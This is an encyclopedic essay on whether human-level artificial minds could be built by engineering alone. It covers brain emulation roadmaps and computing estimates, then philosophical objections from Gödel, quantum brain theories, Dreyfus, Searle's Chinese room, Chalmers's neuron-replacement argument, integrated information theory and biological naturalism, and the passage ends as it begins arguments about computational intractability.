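# Could human-level artificial minds be built by engineering alone? The debate over simulating the human brain

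## The claim that building a mind is an engineering problem

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry and combine its electrical signals. Some scientists and engineers think a machine could do what the brain does, and that building one is mainly an engineering problem. In their view, science already has the principles, and the rest requires money, skill and scale. Others think something is missing, perhaps a theory of how the brain works, biological detail that present models leave out, or a property that no computer can have. "Human-level" here means able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people do, about as well as they do them. Whether such a machine would also be conscious is a separate question.

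### Neurons, spikes and a little arithmetic

A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends signals out along a fibre called an axon. Most neurons in large brains signal with spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses. One neuron affects another through a junction called a synapse. A spike arriving at an excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to spike, while one arriving at an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. Neurons connected by synapses form a network, and a connectome is a map of those connections down to single synapses.

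The simplest useful model of a neuron is the point neuron, which has no shape. It adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The idea goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that a fixed number of its synapses must be active at nearly the same moment to fire it, and that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. They also assumed that the only significant delay is at the synapse and that the network never changes.

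Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 2, excitatory synapses from cells A, B and C, and an inhibitory synapse from D. If only A fires, the excitatory inputs sum to 1 and the neuron stays silent. If A and C fire together, the sum is 2 and the neuron fires one step later. If all four cells fire, the neuron stays silent even though the sum is 3, because D inhibits it. With a threshold of 1, the same neuron computes "A or B or C, unless D", and with a threshold of 3, it computes "A and B and C, unless D".

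Even small networks of such cells can do something that looks psychological. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels briefly warm, while one that stays there feels only cold. McCulloch and Pitts designed a network that reproduces this illusion with two receptors, two intermediate cells and two output cells. Its "cold" output fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. Its "warm" output fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago.

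Later models give each synapse a strength, written as a decimal number, so the computing power they need is usually measured in FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. A point neuron needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per synapse at each time step, so a neuron with 1,000 synapses, simulated at 1,000 steps a second, requires about 2 million FLOP/s. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives a similar figure of one to ten million operations a second for a fairly simple model neuron. A biophysical neuron, which has branches and ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane), requires far more.

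### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls the building of a mind an engineering problem usually means four things at once:

1. A computer could in principle do what a brain does.
2. Science already has the principles that the builders would need.
3. The hardware is large enough, or soon will be.
4. The work that remains is a matter of scale and skill.

The first claim is much weaker than the other three, and a lot of confusion comes from arguing for it and then treating all four as established.

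The claim usually rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory) can compute anything a physical system can. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) builds on this thesis but acknowledges that it does not show the computation to be feasible. A person can therefore accept that some computer could perform the computation and still think that nobody could ever afford or build it.

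The first claim also does not imply the second. McCulloch and Pitts argued that any network that changes as it learns is equivalent to a fictitious network with fixed connections. But they did not consider this formal equivalence "a factual explanation". They thought real learning was an enduring change in the nervous system that survives sleep, anaesthesia and coma. Their mathematics shows that a suitable network exists, but not which network it is or how to find it.

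Even if the hardware claim is true, the goal can remain out of reach. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published the map of their connections in 1986. By Schons's count, a single chip of that decade could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, yet he concedes that there is still no great computational model of the worm. He says this is because nobody has measured enough of what the neurons do to set the numbers in the equations.

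The fourth claim needs a test, since an optimist can describe almost any unsolved problem as a matter of scale. Sandberg and Bostrom offer a decent one, which is to ask what extra money would achieve. If scanning speed or computing power is the limit, funders can build more facilities fairly easily. They warn that extra money does less to close gaps in the understanding of the brain. By this test, a problem is an engineering problem to the extent that a larger budget reliably reduces it.

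### Copying a brain or designing a mind

The second claim means different things depending on whether the builders copy a brain or design a mind. Copying a brain means scanning it, working out how its parts behave, and running the result on a computer. AI researchers try to design a mind, using whatever methods produce the abilities. Schons compares designed minds to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames rather than feathers and muscles. Designers can ignore most of what copiers need to know about how neurons and synapses behave, but they need principles of intelligence, or at least a training method that finds workable solutions for them. The objection that we do not understand the brain therefore means something different for each route, and failure on one is weak evidence about the other.

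Whether a mind can be built by copying a brain depends heavily on what counts as a copy. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish simulation from emulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce the causes inside it. An emulation also reproduces the system's internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

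They take the distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom, who also state it formally. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. The brain then follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model with rules F and G simulates the brain if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, in which the model's error only has to stay below the brain's own noise.

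Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. This thought experiment concerns copying a particular person. It gives no reason to doubt that a system trained on the writing of millions could be human-level without being a copy of anyone.

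The term "brain simulator" is used more loosely outside the report. Schons, who led the project, says in his essay that language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. In a May 2026 article published by the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, he calls them brain simulators "in a sense", because they reproduce some human behaviour. This later remark fits the report's definition better.

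For a model to count as an emulation at all, however inaccurate, Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, has it as a plain list. A minimal brain emulation must

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- include the diversity of cell types;
- use point neurons or something more detailed;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

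The threshold for a "whole brain" is unsettled even between the two editions, with 90% of the neurons required in one and 95% in the other. The lack of any requirement for learning is more striking. A model whose synapses never change could satisfy all five conditions, but it could hardly be human-level, since people learn new tasks all the time. Schons's personal list is more demanding. It includes wiring that changes with activity, hormones and other modulating systems, and some cells that are not neurons. He adds that no existing model has everything on the list.

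### From nerve logic to hardware forecasts

The comparison of brains with computers became more quantitative with John von Neumann, the mathematician after whom the standard computer design is named. Yale University invited him to lecture on the subject in 1956, but illness prevented him. According to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, his unfinished manuscript was published in May 1958, after his death, as *The Computer and the Brain*. The book has 82 pages by the count of History of Information, with one part on the computer and a second that compares the brain with it.

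Von Neumann observed that a nerve pulse can stand for the digit 1 and its absence for 0, which gives the nervous system what he called a "prima facie digital character". Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) quotes this alongside a different reading by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who call the brain "a massively parallel analog machine". Many parts of a parallel machine work at the same time, and the signals in an analog machine vary smoothly instead of taking only fixed values. Von Neumann's "prima facie" allows for this, and later in the book he described the brain's notation as statistical. The disagreement bears on the second claim. The point neuron is already nearly the right part if on-or-off pulses carry everything that matters, but if smoothly varying quantities matter too, a network of point neurons may lose what makes a brain work.

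By the 1980s and 1990s the argument had moved to hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who popularised the idea of replacing a brain, neuron by neuron, with software, estimated the brain's computing needs by scaling up from the retina. The inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. Sandberg and Bostrom list both estimates among many others.

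Forecasters turn such a figure into a date by extending the trend in computer prices. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the processing power a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every 5.6 years. If that trend holds, an estimate of the brain's needs that is a thousand times too low shifts the date by only about 17 years. Hardware forecasts can therefore tolerate large errors in the estimate, but they concern only the third claim. A machine with enough FLOP/s would still need a suitable program.

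### The 2008 roadmap

The most developed case for copying a brain came out of a two-day workshop in May 2007 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. In the roadmap that followed, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described whole brain emulation (an emulation of nearly all the neurons in one brain) as "a formidable engineering and research problem". They thought it had one advantage over AI in that its goal was well defined, while nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

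Their central idea is that people might build a working mind by copying a brain, without having a theory of intelligence. They argue that emulating a brain requires a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not an understanding of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. Suppose that rhythmic activity across many neurons is essential for thought. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of those properties will produce it, even if the modellers do not know about it.

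Sandberg and Bostrom do not push this all the way. Someone has to decide which data are relevant and to recognise whether the finished model behaves properly, and both take some understanding of function. How much depends on the level of detail, for which they adapted a ladder from the neuroscientist John Fiala:

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract processing modules, as in classic AI |
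| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing states of their synapses |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages across the membrane |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and signalling chemicals |
| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes |
| 9 | Also where those complexes sit in the cell |
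| 10 | Single molecules and their random behaviour |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

The more detailed a brain simulation is, the more computing power it needs, but the less its builders must understand about how the brain works. The least detailed models need little computing power, but their builders must understand what whole brain regions compute, which is very hard. The most detailed models require knowledge only of physics and chemistry, which scientists understand much better, but they need an impossible amount of computing power. Copying the brain is attractive if there is a level of detail in between at which both the understanding and the computing power are within reach.

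Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that its larger and slower events do not depend on the details of its smaller and faster ones. Computers have this property, which is why one can emulate a computer's logic without modelling the currents in its chips. Simulating a turbulent fluid, which lacks it, requires modelling even the smallest eddies.

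In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the necessary level somewhere between 4 and 6, while two thought that level 8 or 9 might be needed at first. This is weak evidence, because the roadmap's acknowledgments list only thirteen participants, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are probably more hopeful about it than neuroscientists at large. The range is also wider than it looks, because level 6 takes ten million times as much computing power as level 4 by the roadmap's estimates.

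In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected that computing power and funding for large scanning facilities would be most likely to limit progress. The summary sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) instead identifies the quantity and quality of experimental data as the main barrier. More funding would ease some of that shortage by letting laboratories scan more tissue and record from more cells, but other parts look like unsolved scientific problems. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody can yet reliably infer how neurons behave from how they look and connect, which is called the structure-to-function problem. They also leave open which biological details an emulation must include, calling that a "strictly empirical question". They want researchers to settle it first in worms, fish larvae and flies, by measuring activity, wiring and molecules in the same animals.

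## Philosophical arguments: could a computer match a brain, and would it have a mind?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the case that people will build a human-level machine into numbered premises, which makes it easy to see what a sceptic has to deny. He calls it the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
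3. An emulation of it would be an AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something gets in the way.

Chalmers defines an AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" as within centuries. Disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could keep such a system from being built in that time.

Premise 1 is a more modest claim than it looks. A machine in this sense is a complex system whose parts obey laws and affect each other in lawful ways, so hearts and livers are machines too. Denying the premise requires something like Descartes's view that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers is a milder kind of dualist who thinks consciousness involves something in nature beyond the physical facts. But he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical affects behaviour in a way that a machine could not reproduce, though he doesn't regard the matter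 as entirely settled.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that one can simulate the brain's smallest physical processes as closely as one likes. This supports only the possibility of emulation in principle, because it involves the finest level of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, and Chalmers concedes that simulating the microphysics of a whole brain would probably strain anyone's resources. The premise therefore requires one of the coarser levels to be enough. He also points out that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight, which is a reason to expect progress but not to expect enough of it by any particular date.

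Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence only by what a system does or would do. If an emulation behaves roughly as a person would, it is roughly as intelligent as that person, whether or not it feels anything.

He also offers a separate argument that applies better to designed minds. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A sceptic can reply that evolution, though it succeeded, may have needed an enormously complex history or a great deal of luck.

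In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought the main bottleneck was software, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sufficient computing power alone would produce it.

### Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds outrun machines

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a mathematical theorem rules out any machine as a complete model of the mind. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules) containing a moderate amount of number theory can prove every truth of arithmetic. For any such system S, one can write a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, G would be false and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, it does not prove G, and G is true.

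Jason Megill, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, explains how Lucas used this. In outline:

1. Suppose that someone claims a human mind is a certain machine.
2. The machine has only a definite number of types of operation and starting assumptions, so one can write them down as a formal system S. The theorems of S are the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce.
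3. If S is consistent, the machine can never produce the Gödel sentence of S.
4. A human can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the human mind is not that machine, and the same recipe works against any other machine.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom doesn't help, because that creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence.

The problem is in step 4. A human can see only that the sentence is true *if S is consistent*, and a formal system of this kind can prove that conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, the human has to know that S is consistent. But the claim under attack is that S describes the human's own reasoning, so she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they have no advantage over the machine. The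 philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas published his argument.

Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they drop once they notice them. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could assert anything, whereas people generally reject absurd claims, such as that they live on Mars. This doesn't show that people are consistent, because someone could hold contradictory beliefs and never reason from the contradiction, or people might reason by rules under which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Lucas also suggested that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if that is so, the assumption could still be false.

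Other critics challenged different steps of the argument. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires understanding the system very well, and the system behind a human mind may be too complicated for any human to understand. C. H. Whiteley applied Lucas's method to Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, and if he doesn't, there is a truth that he cannot consistently assert but other people can. Few would conclude from this that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

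The physicist Roger Penrose reformulated the argument in 1994. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything a mathematician can work out. She knows that she is sound, meaning that she accepts only truths, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the statement that she is F, is also sound. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But on this supposition F′ also captures everything she can work out, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concludes that no formal system captures her reasoning.

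Chalmers considers the claim that a mathematician knows her reasoning is sound the most vulnerable part of Penrose's argument, and has tried to show that it leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians' mistakes also count against the claim. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years. Penrose answers that only "unassailable" truths count and that mathematicians can correct their errors by their own standards, but Drew McDermott complained that Penrose never made clear what "unassailable" means.

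Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem alone does not show which is true.

Lucas claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect, so even if he were right, the practical consequences would be small. A computer that couldn't show that its own Gödel sentence is true could still write software, diagnose patients and prove most theorems of interest. Most people have never shown that a Gödel sentence is true either. Some newer mathematical arguments concern whether anyone could find a human-like program by learning in a feasible amount of time, which doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

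### Quantum physics in the brain

Penrose also concluded that if human understanding is beyond any computation, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can calculate. He looks for this process where quantum physics meets gravity. With Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, he proposed that it occurs in microtubules, the hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, Orch OR, the proteins enter a superposition, a combination of two or more states. Gravity makes the superposition collapse, and each collapse comes with a moment of experience. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the Gödel argument "a thoroughly dead horse" and the quantum proposal a completely distinct issue. That seems right, since the brain might use quantum effects even if Lucas and Penrose were wrong about Gödel.

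Contact with the surroundings tends to reveal which state a system is in, which destroys the superposition. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long it takes in a brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have a million ions both inside and outside. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion reveals where an ion is, and among a million ions the first such collision comes after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

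Tegmark considered a kink of electric charge that travels along a microtubule and is in two places at once. He estimated that the nearest ion alone would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take hundredths of a second or more, which is more than ten orders of magnitude longer. He concluded that the brain is a classical system and that nothing is fundamentally wrong with ordinary neural network models.

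In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, and said that no current quantum theory required this. But they objected that Tegmark had tested a microtubule model that nobody held. In Orch OR, each protein is in two shapes at once, and its atomic nuclei shift by about the width of a nucleus, some ten million times less than the distance Tegmark used. They also pointed out that his formula wrongly makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises. With their corrections, superpositions would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. To reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, they had to assume that a gel around the microtubules shields them and orders the nearby water.

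So the case against superpositions of whole neurons is strong, but the case against superpositions in microtubules is less settled. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* reaches much the same conclusion.

According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, later versions of Orch OR, from 2014 on, need superpositions to last only about 10⁻⁷ seconds. Proponents must then explain how ten million collapses a second add up to seeing a visual scene, which takes several hundred milliseconds. Ma and Wang also describe experiments in which energy from light spread along microtubules in a way that is hard to explain by classical hopping alone, and in which anaesthetics shortened the distance it travelled. Most of this evidence comes from preparations outside the living brain.

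There is also some evidence from animals. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, injected rats with a drug that stabilises microtubules and then gave them the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright, and losing it is a standard sign of unconsciousness. Wiest (2025), whose laboratory ran the experiment, reports in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that the effect was large and counts it in favour of Orch OR. The result suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but neurons also use them to transport proteins to synapses, which could explain the effect without quantum computation. Wiest argues that isoflurane does not seem to weaken synapses by way of microtubules. Even if he is right, that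 rules out only one ordinary explanation and does not show that microtubules perform quantum computation.

Much of this may not matter for performance. A conventional computer can calculate ordinary quantum mechanics, although the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Emulating a quantum brain might therefore take a great deal of computation, but only Penrose's uncomputable process would make it impossible for a computer, and nobody has observed such a process. Chalmers adds that if it exists, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses it too. This reply defends the possibility of an artificial mind but weakens the claim that engineering alone could produce one, because the builders would first need an understanding of physics that nobody has.

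### If the brain is analogue

A less exotic objection is that voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly, while a digital computer stores each value with a limited number of digits. If the brain's behaviour depended on the infinitely many digits that a smooth quantity can have, no digital copy would be exact. Hagan and colleagues mention in a footnote that such smooth, analogue mechanisms might be uncomputable in Penrose's sense, but they reject the idea for chemical signalling at synapses because neurons release their chemical messengers in separate packets.

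The more general reply is that digits smaller than the noise carry no information. Tegmark's figures allow a rough estimate of how precise one neuron's voltage is. The voltage rises by about 0.1 volts when the neuron fires, as a million ions cross the membrane, which implies a capacitance C of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹² farads. Heat makes this voltage jitter by about √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, or about 0.00005 volts at body temperature. Dividing 0.1 by 0.00005 gives 2,000 distinguishable levels, or about 11 bits of usable precision (2¹¹ = 2,048).

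An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number in a computer has 24 bits of precision, so its steps are thousands of times finer than the jitter. If the ion count is wrong by a factor of 100, the answer changes by only about three bits. The real precision is probably lower than 11 bits, because heat is not the only source of noise. For instance, chance partly determines whether a synapse releases its messenger at all.

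Rounding errors this small can still grow, but so can the brain's own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard for emulation allows such errors. The analogue objection is stronger as a point about how much computation emulation needs, because a digital computer has to calculate step by step the smooth changes that occur physically in a brain.

### Dreyfus on skill and common sense

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a different argument against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At the time, most AI researchers wrote programs that applied explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus argued that beginners follow rules, but an expert driver or chess player sees what the situation calls for, and often cannot explain how. He also argued that rules need interpreting. If a second rule is needed to determine when the first applies, a third is needed for the second, and so on without end.

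He thought common sense was harder still. Suppose a guest arrives with flowers and the host goes to look for a vase. Anyone who hears this knows that the flowers need water, that the host is probably pleased, and that the vase is not a weapon. The list of such facts has no obvious end, and a program with a very long list would still have to find the few that matter at the moment.

This argument has held up well as a criticism of hand-written rules, but it does not show that a machine cannot have common sense. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus could accept the brain as a mechanical system that works without symbolic rules. A neural network that learns from examples is roughly that kind of system. The computer running it does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not hand-written rules about objects such as vases.

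Dreyfus later raised a different worry about such networks, that one could learn its examples perfectly and still generalise from them in a way no human would. He illustrated this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He suspected that to generalise as people do, a machine would need something like a human body and human needs. This is much weaker than his 1972 objection, because it amounts to a prediction about which mistakes learning systems will make, and researchers can test it.

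### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle was willing to grant that a computer could perform as well as a person. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape and passes back the ones the rules prescribe. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program does nothing that he isn't doing, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

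Many people answer that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. He replied that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

The brain simulator reply comes closest to the question of copying a brain. Suppose a program reproduces, neuron by neuron, what happens in the brain of a Chinese speaker, instead of manipulating sentences. According to the reply, the program would then understand Chinese if the speaker does. Searle responds by imagining a man who operates a huge set of water pipes, with a valve for every synapse. The man opens and closes valves according to the rules, and the right answer comes out at the end. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because they reproduce only the pattern of neuron firings and not the brain's power to cause mental states. He compares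 this to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which nobody expects to get anyone wet.

The storm comparison assumes that understanding is like wetness, which a simulated storm lacks, rather than like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator really does perform. That assumption is what the two sides dispute, so the comparison can't settle the question.

The water-pipe and Chinese room arguments also rely heavily on intuitions about systems that nobody can picture properly. Using the point-neuron estimate, simulating one second of activity in a brain of 86 billion neurons takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, even with only 1,000 synapses per neuron. A man performing one operation a second would need more than five billion years. It isn't clear that anyone's intuition about what such a system would understand is reliable. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) makes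 the related point that it seems absurd that water pipes could be conscious, but it seems just as absurd that a mass of neurons could be, even though brains are conscious.

Searle regarded brains as machines that think. He allowed that people might build another such machine, as long as it had the brain's causal powers and did not merely run a program.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers tried to get past this exchange of intuitions by defending the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. It doesn't matter what the components are made of.

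Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy of a person, which he calls Robot, could have the same organisation as the person and yet feel nothing. He then imagines replacing one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, then replacing a second neuron, and so on until only chips are left. The person's behaviour never changes, because every part affects its neighbours just as before. But the series begins with someone who has vivid experiences and ends with Robot, which has none, so the experiences must disappear along the way.

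Conscious experience might vanish all at once. Replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would then switch off a whole field of experience, and swapping the part back and forth would turn that field on and off. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because no known fundamental law has such a jump.

Experience might instead fade gradually along the series. Joe, who is halfway along, is watching a basketball game. He says that the uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he experiences a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. Joe is conscious, rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences and has no way of finding out. Chalmers considers this implausible too. The remaining option is that experience stays the same throughout the series, in which case Robot is conscious.

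Chalmers offers this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof, and there are several ways to resist it. Searle imagined such a patient feeling her sight disappear while hearing her own voice report that she sees perfectly well. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has raised what he calls the audience problem. Someone who doubts that chips can support experience has no reason to trust the half-silicon patient's reports of her experience, since she would say the same things either way. This is a good reply to anyone who treats her testimony as evidence, but it is less effective against Chalmers, who argues that it is implausible for a conscious being to be so thoroughly mistaken.

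Andreas Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if only neurons and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness requires. The laws of nature may not allow other materials to do the same job. Chalmers assumes a chip that matches a neuron perfectly, and says in his 2010 article that the possibility of such copies is a substantive claim. The argument also covers only systems organised like a brain in fine detail. It may reassure someone who wants to copy a brain, but it implies almost nothing about whether a designed mind with a quite different organisation would be conscious.

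### Theories on which a perfect simulation feels nothing

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a sharper conclusion than Searle's. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole. The theory measures this with Φ ("phi"), which is roughly how much of the system's cause-and-effect structure is lost when the system is divided into parts. If signals run through a system in only one direction, its Φ is zero, and the theory implies that it isn't conscious.

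Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a machine's physical wiring, not its software. Each transistor in an ordinary computer affects only a few others at a time, so the theory treats the computer as many small systems, each with very little Φ. Loading a different program does not change the wiring, so a computer running a perfect simulation of a human brain would be hardly more conscious than one running a spreadsheet, even if it talked exactly like a person. Neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate spiking neurons, could be different, because its parts might physically affect one another much as neurons do.

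A defender of the theory can therefore agree with Chalmers that a brain stays conscious as chips replace its neurons, provided that each chip is a separate object with the same connections as the neuron it replaces. She would disagree that consciousness survives when the whole pattern moves to one conventional processor.

The theory is very controversial. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large, regular arrangement of simple logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepted this consequence. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a problem with testing the theory. Any network with loops can be matched by a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited time. The theory implies that the looped network may be conscious and the other cannot be, though no behaviour or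 report distinguishes them. It is hard to see what experiment could then support the theory. These objections don't refute the theory, but they make it a poor basis for confidence that simulated brains would feel nothing.

In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth instead defends biological naturalism, a term he takes from Searle for the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. A computer's program can be separated from the machine that runs it, but Seth sees no such clean separation in a brain, because a neuron's activity changes its structure and chemistry, and the cell also has to keep itself alive. He also thinks that experience is closely tied to how the brain predicts and regulates the state of a living body. If he is right, the brain may have no program that could be moved to another machine. He doubts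 that standard digital computers could be conscious, but leaves open that neuromorphic or analogue machines might be.

Critics can accept nearly all of Seth's biology without concluding that consciousness requires metabolism. In brains, arithmetic also occurs alongside metabolism, yet calculators do arithmetic without it. Chalmers's general reply to biological theories, which also applies to Seth's, is that nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and no one has identified a difference that would explain why only living tissue can.

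Seth also faces a dilemma. If the living features of a neuron affect what it does to other neurons, a detailed emulation can include their effects. If they don't, experience could fade without any change in what a person says or does, as it does for Joe at the basketball game. Seth can answer that an emulation that includes the *effects* of metabolism still doesn't metabolise, just as Searle's simulated storm isn't wet. The two sides are then back to disagreeing about whether a simulation can have experience.

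### What each argument would rule out

Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so a simple way to sort these arguments is by what a digital computer could still do if each were sound.

| Argument | Could a digital computer perform like a human? | Would it have a mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | Not in every respect, though the gap might never matter in practice | Penrose says no |
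| Uncomputable quantum processes (Penrose and Hameroff) | Not fully | No |
| Ordinary quantum effects | Yes in principle, perhaps at an impossible cost | Left open |
| Analogue signals | Yes, if noise limits the precision that matters | Left open |
| Skill and common sense (Dreyfus) | Not with hand-written rules, perhaps with learning | Left open |
| Chinese room (Searle) | Yes | Not just by running a program |
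| Gradual replacement (Chalmers) | Yes, if chips can match neurons | Yes, if it keeps the brain's organisation |
| Integrated information theory | Yes | No, on ordinary hardware |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | Left open | Probably not |

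## Mathematical arguments that human-like AI is out of reach

Lucas and Penrose used Gödel's theorem to look for something a machine could never do, even with unlimited time. A newer argument starts from the assumption that some program could do everything a mind does. The question is then whether anyone could find that program with a realistic amount of time and data. This argument depends on the difference between a computable problem and a tractable one.

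A problem is computable if some procedure is certain to solve it eventually. It is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Consider a lock with n on/off switches that opens at only one setting. The problem is computable because trying every setting will eventually open the lock, but there are 2ⁿ settings. At a billion tries a second, a lock with 20 switches takes about a millisecond and one with 50 takes 13 days. A lock with 100 switches takes 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more switches in the same time. A procedure that needed n³ steps, if one existed, would open the 100-switch lock in a millisecond.

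Computer scientists often show that a problem is intractable by proving it NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large family that includes many famous puzzles and scheduling problems. Nobody has found a tractable procedure for the hardest problems in this family. Most researchers believe none exists, although nobody has proved it.

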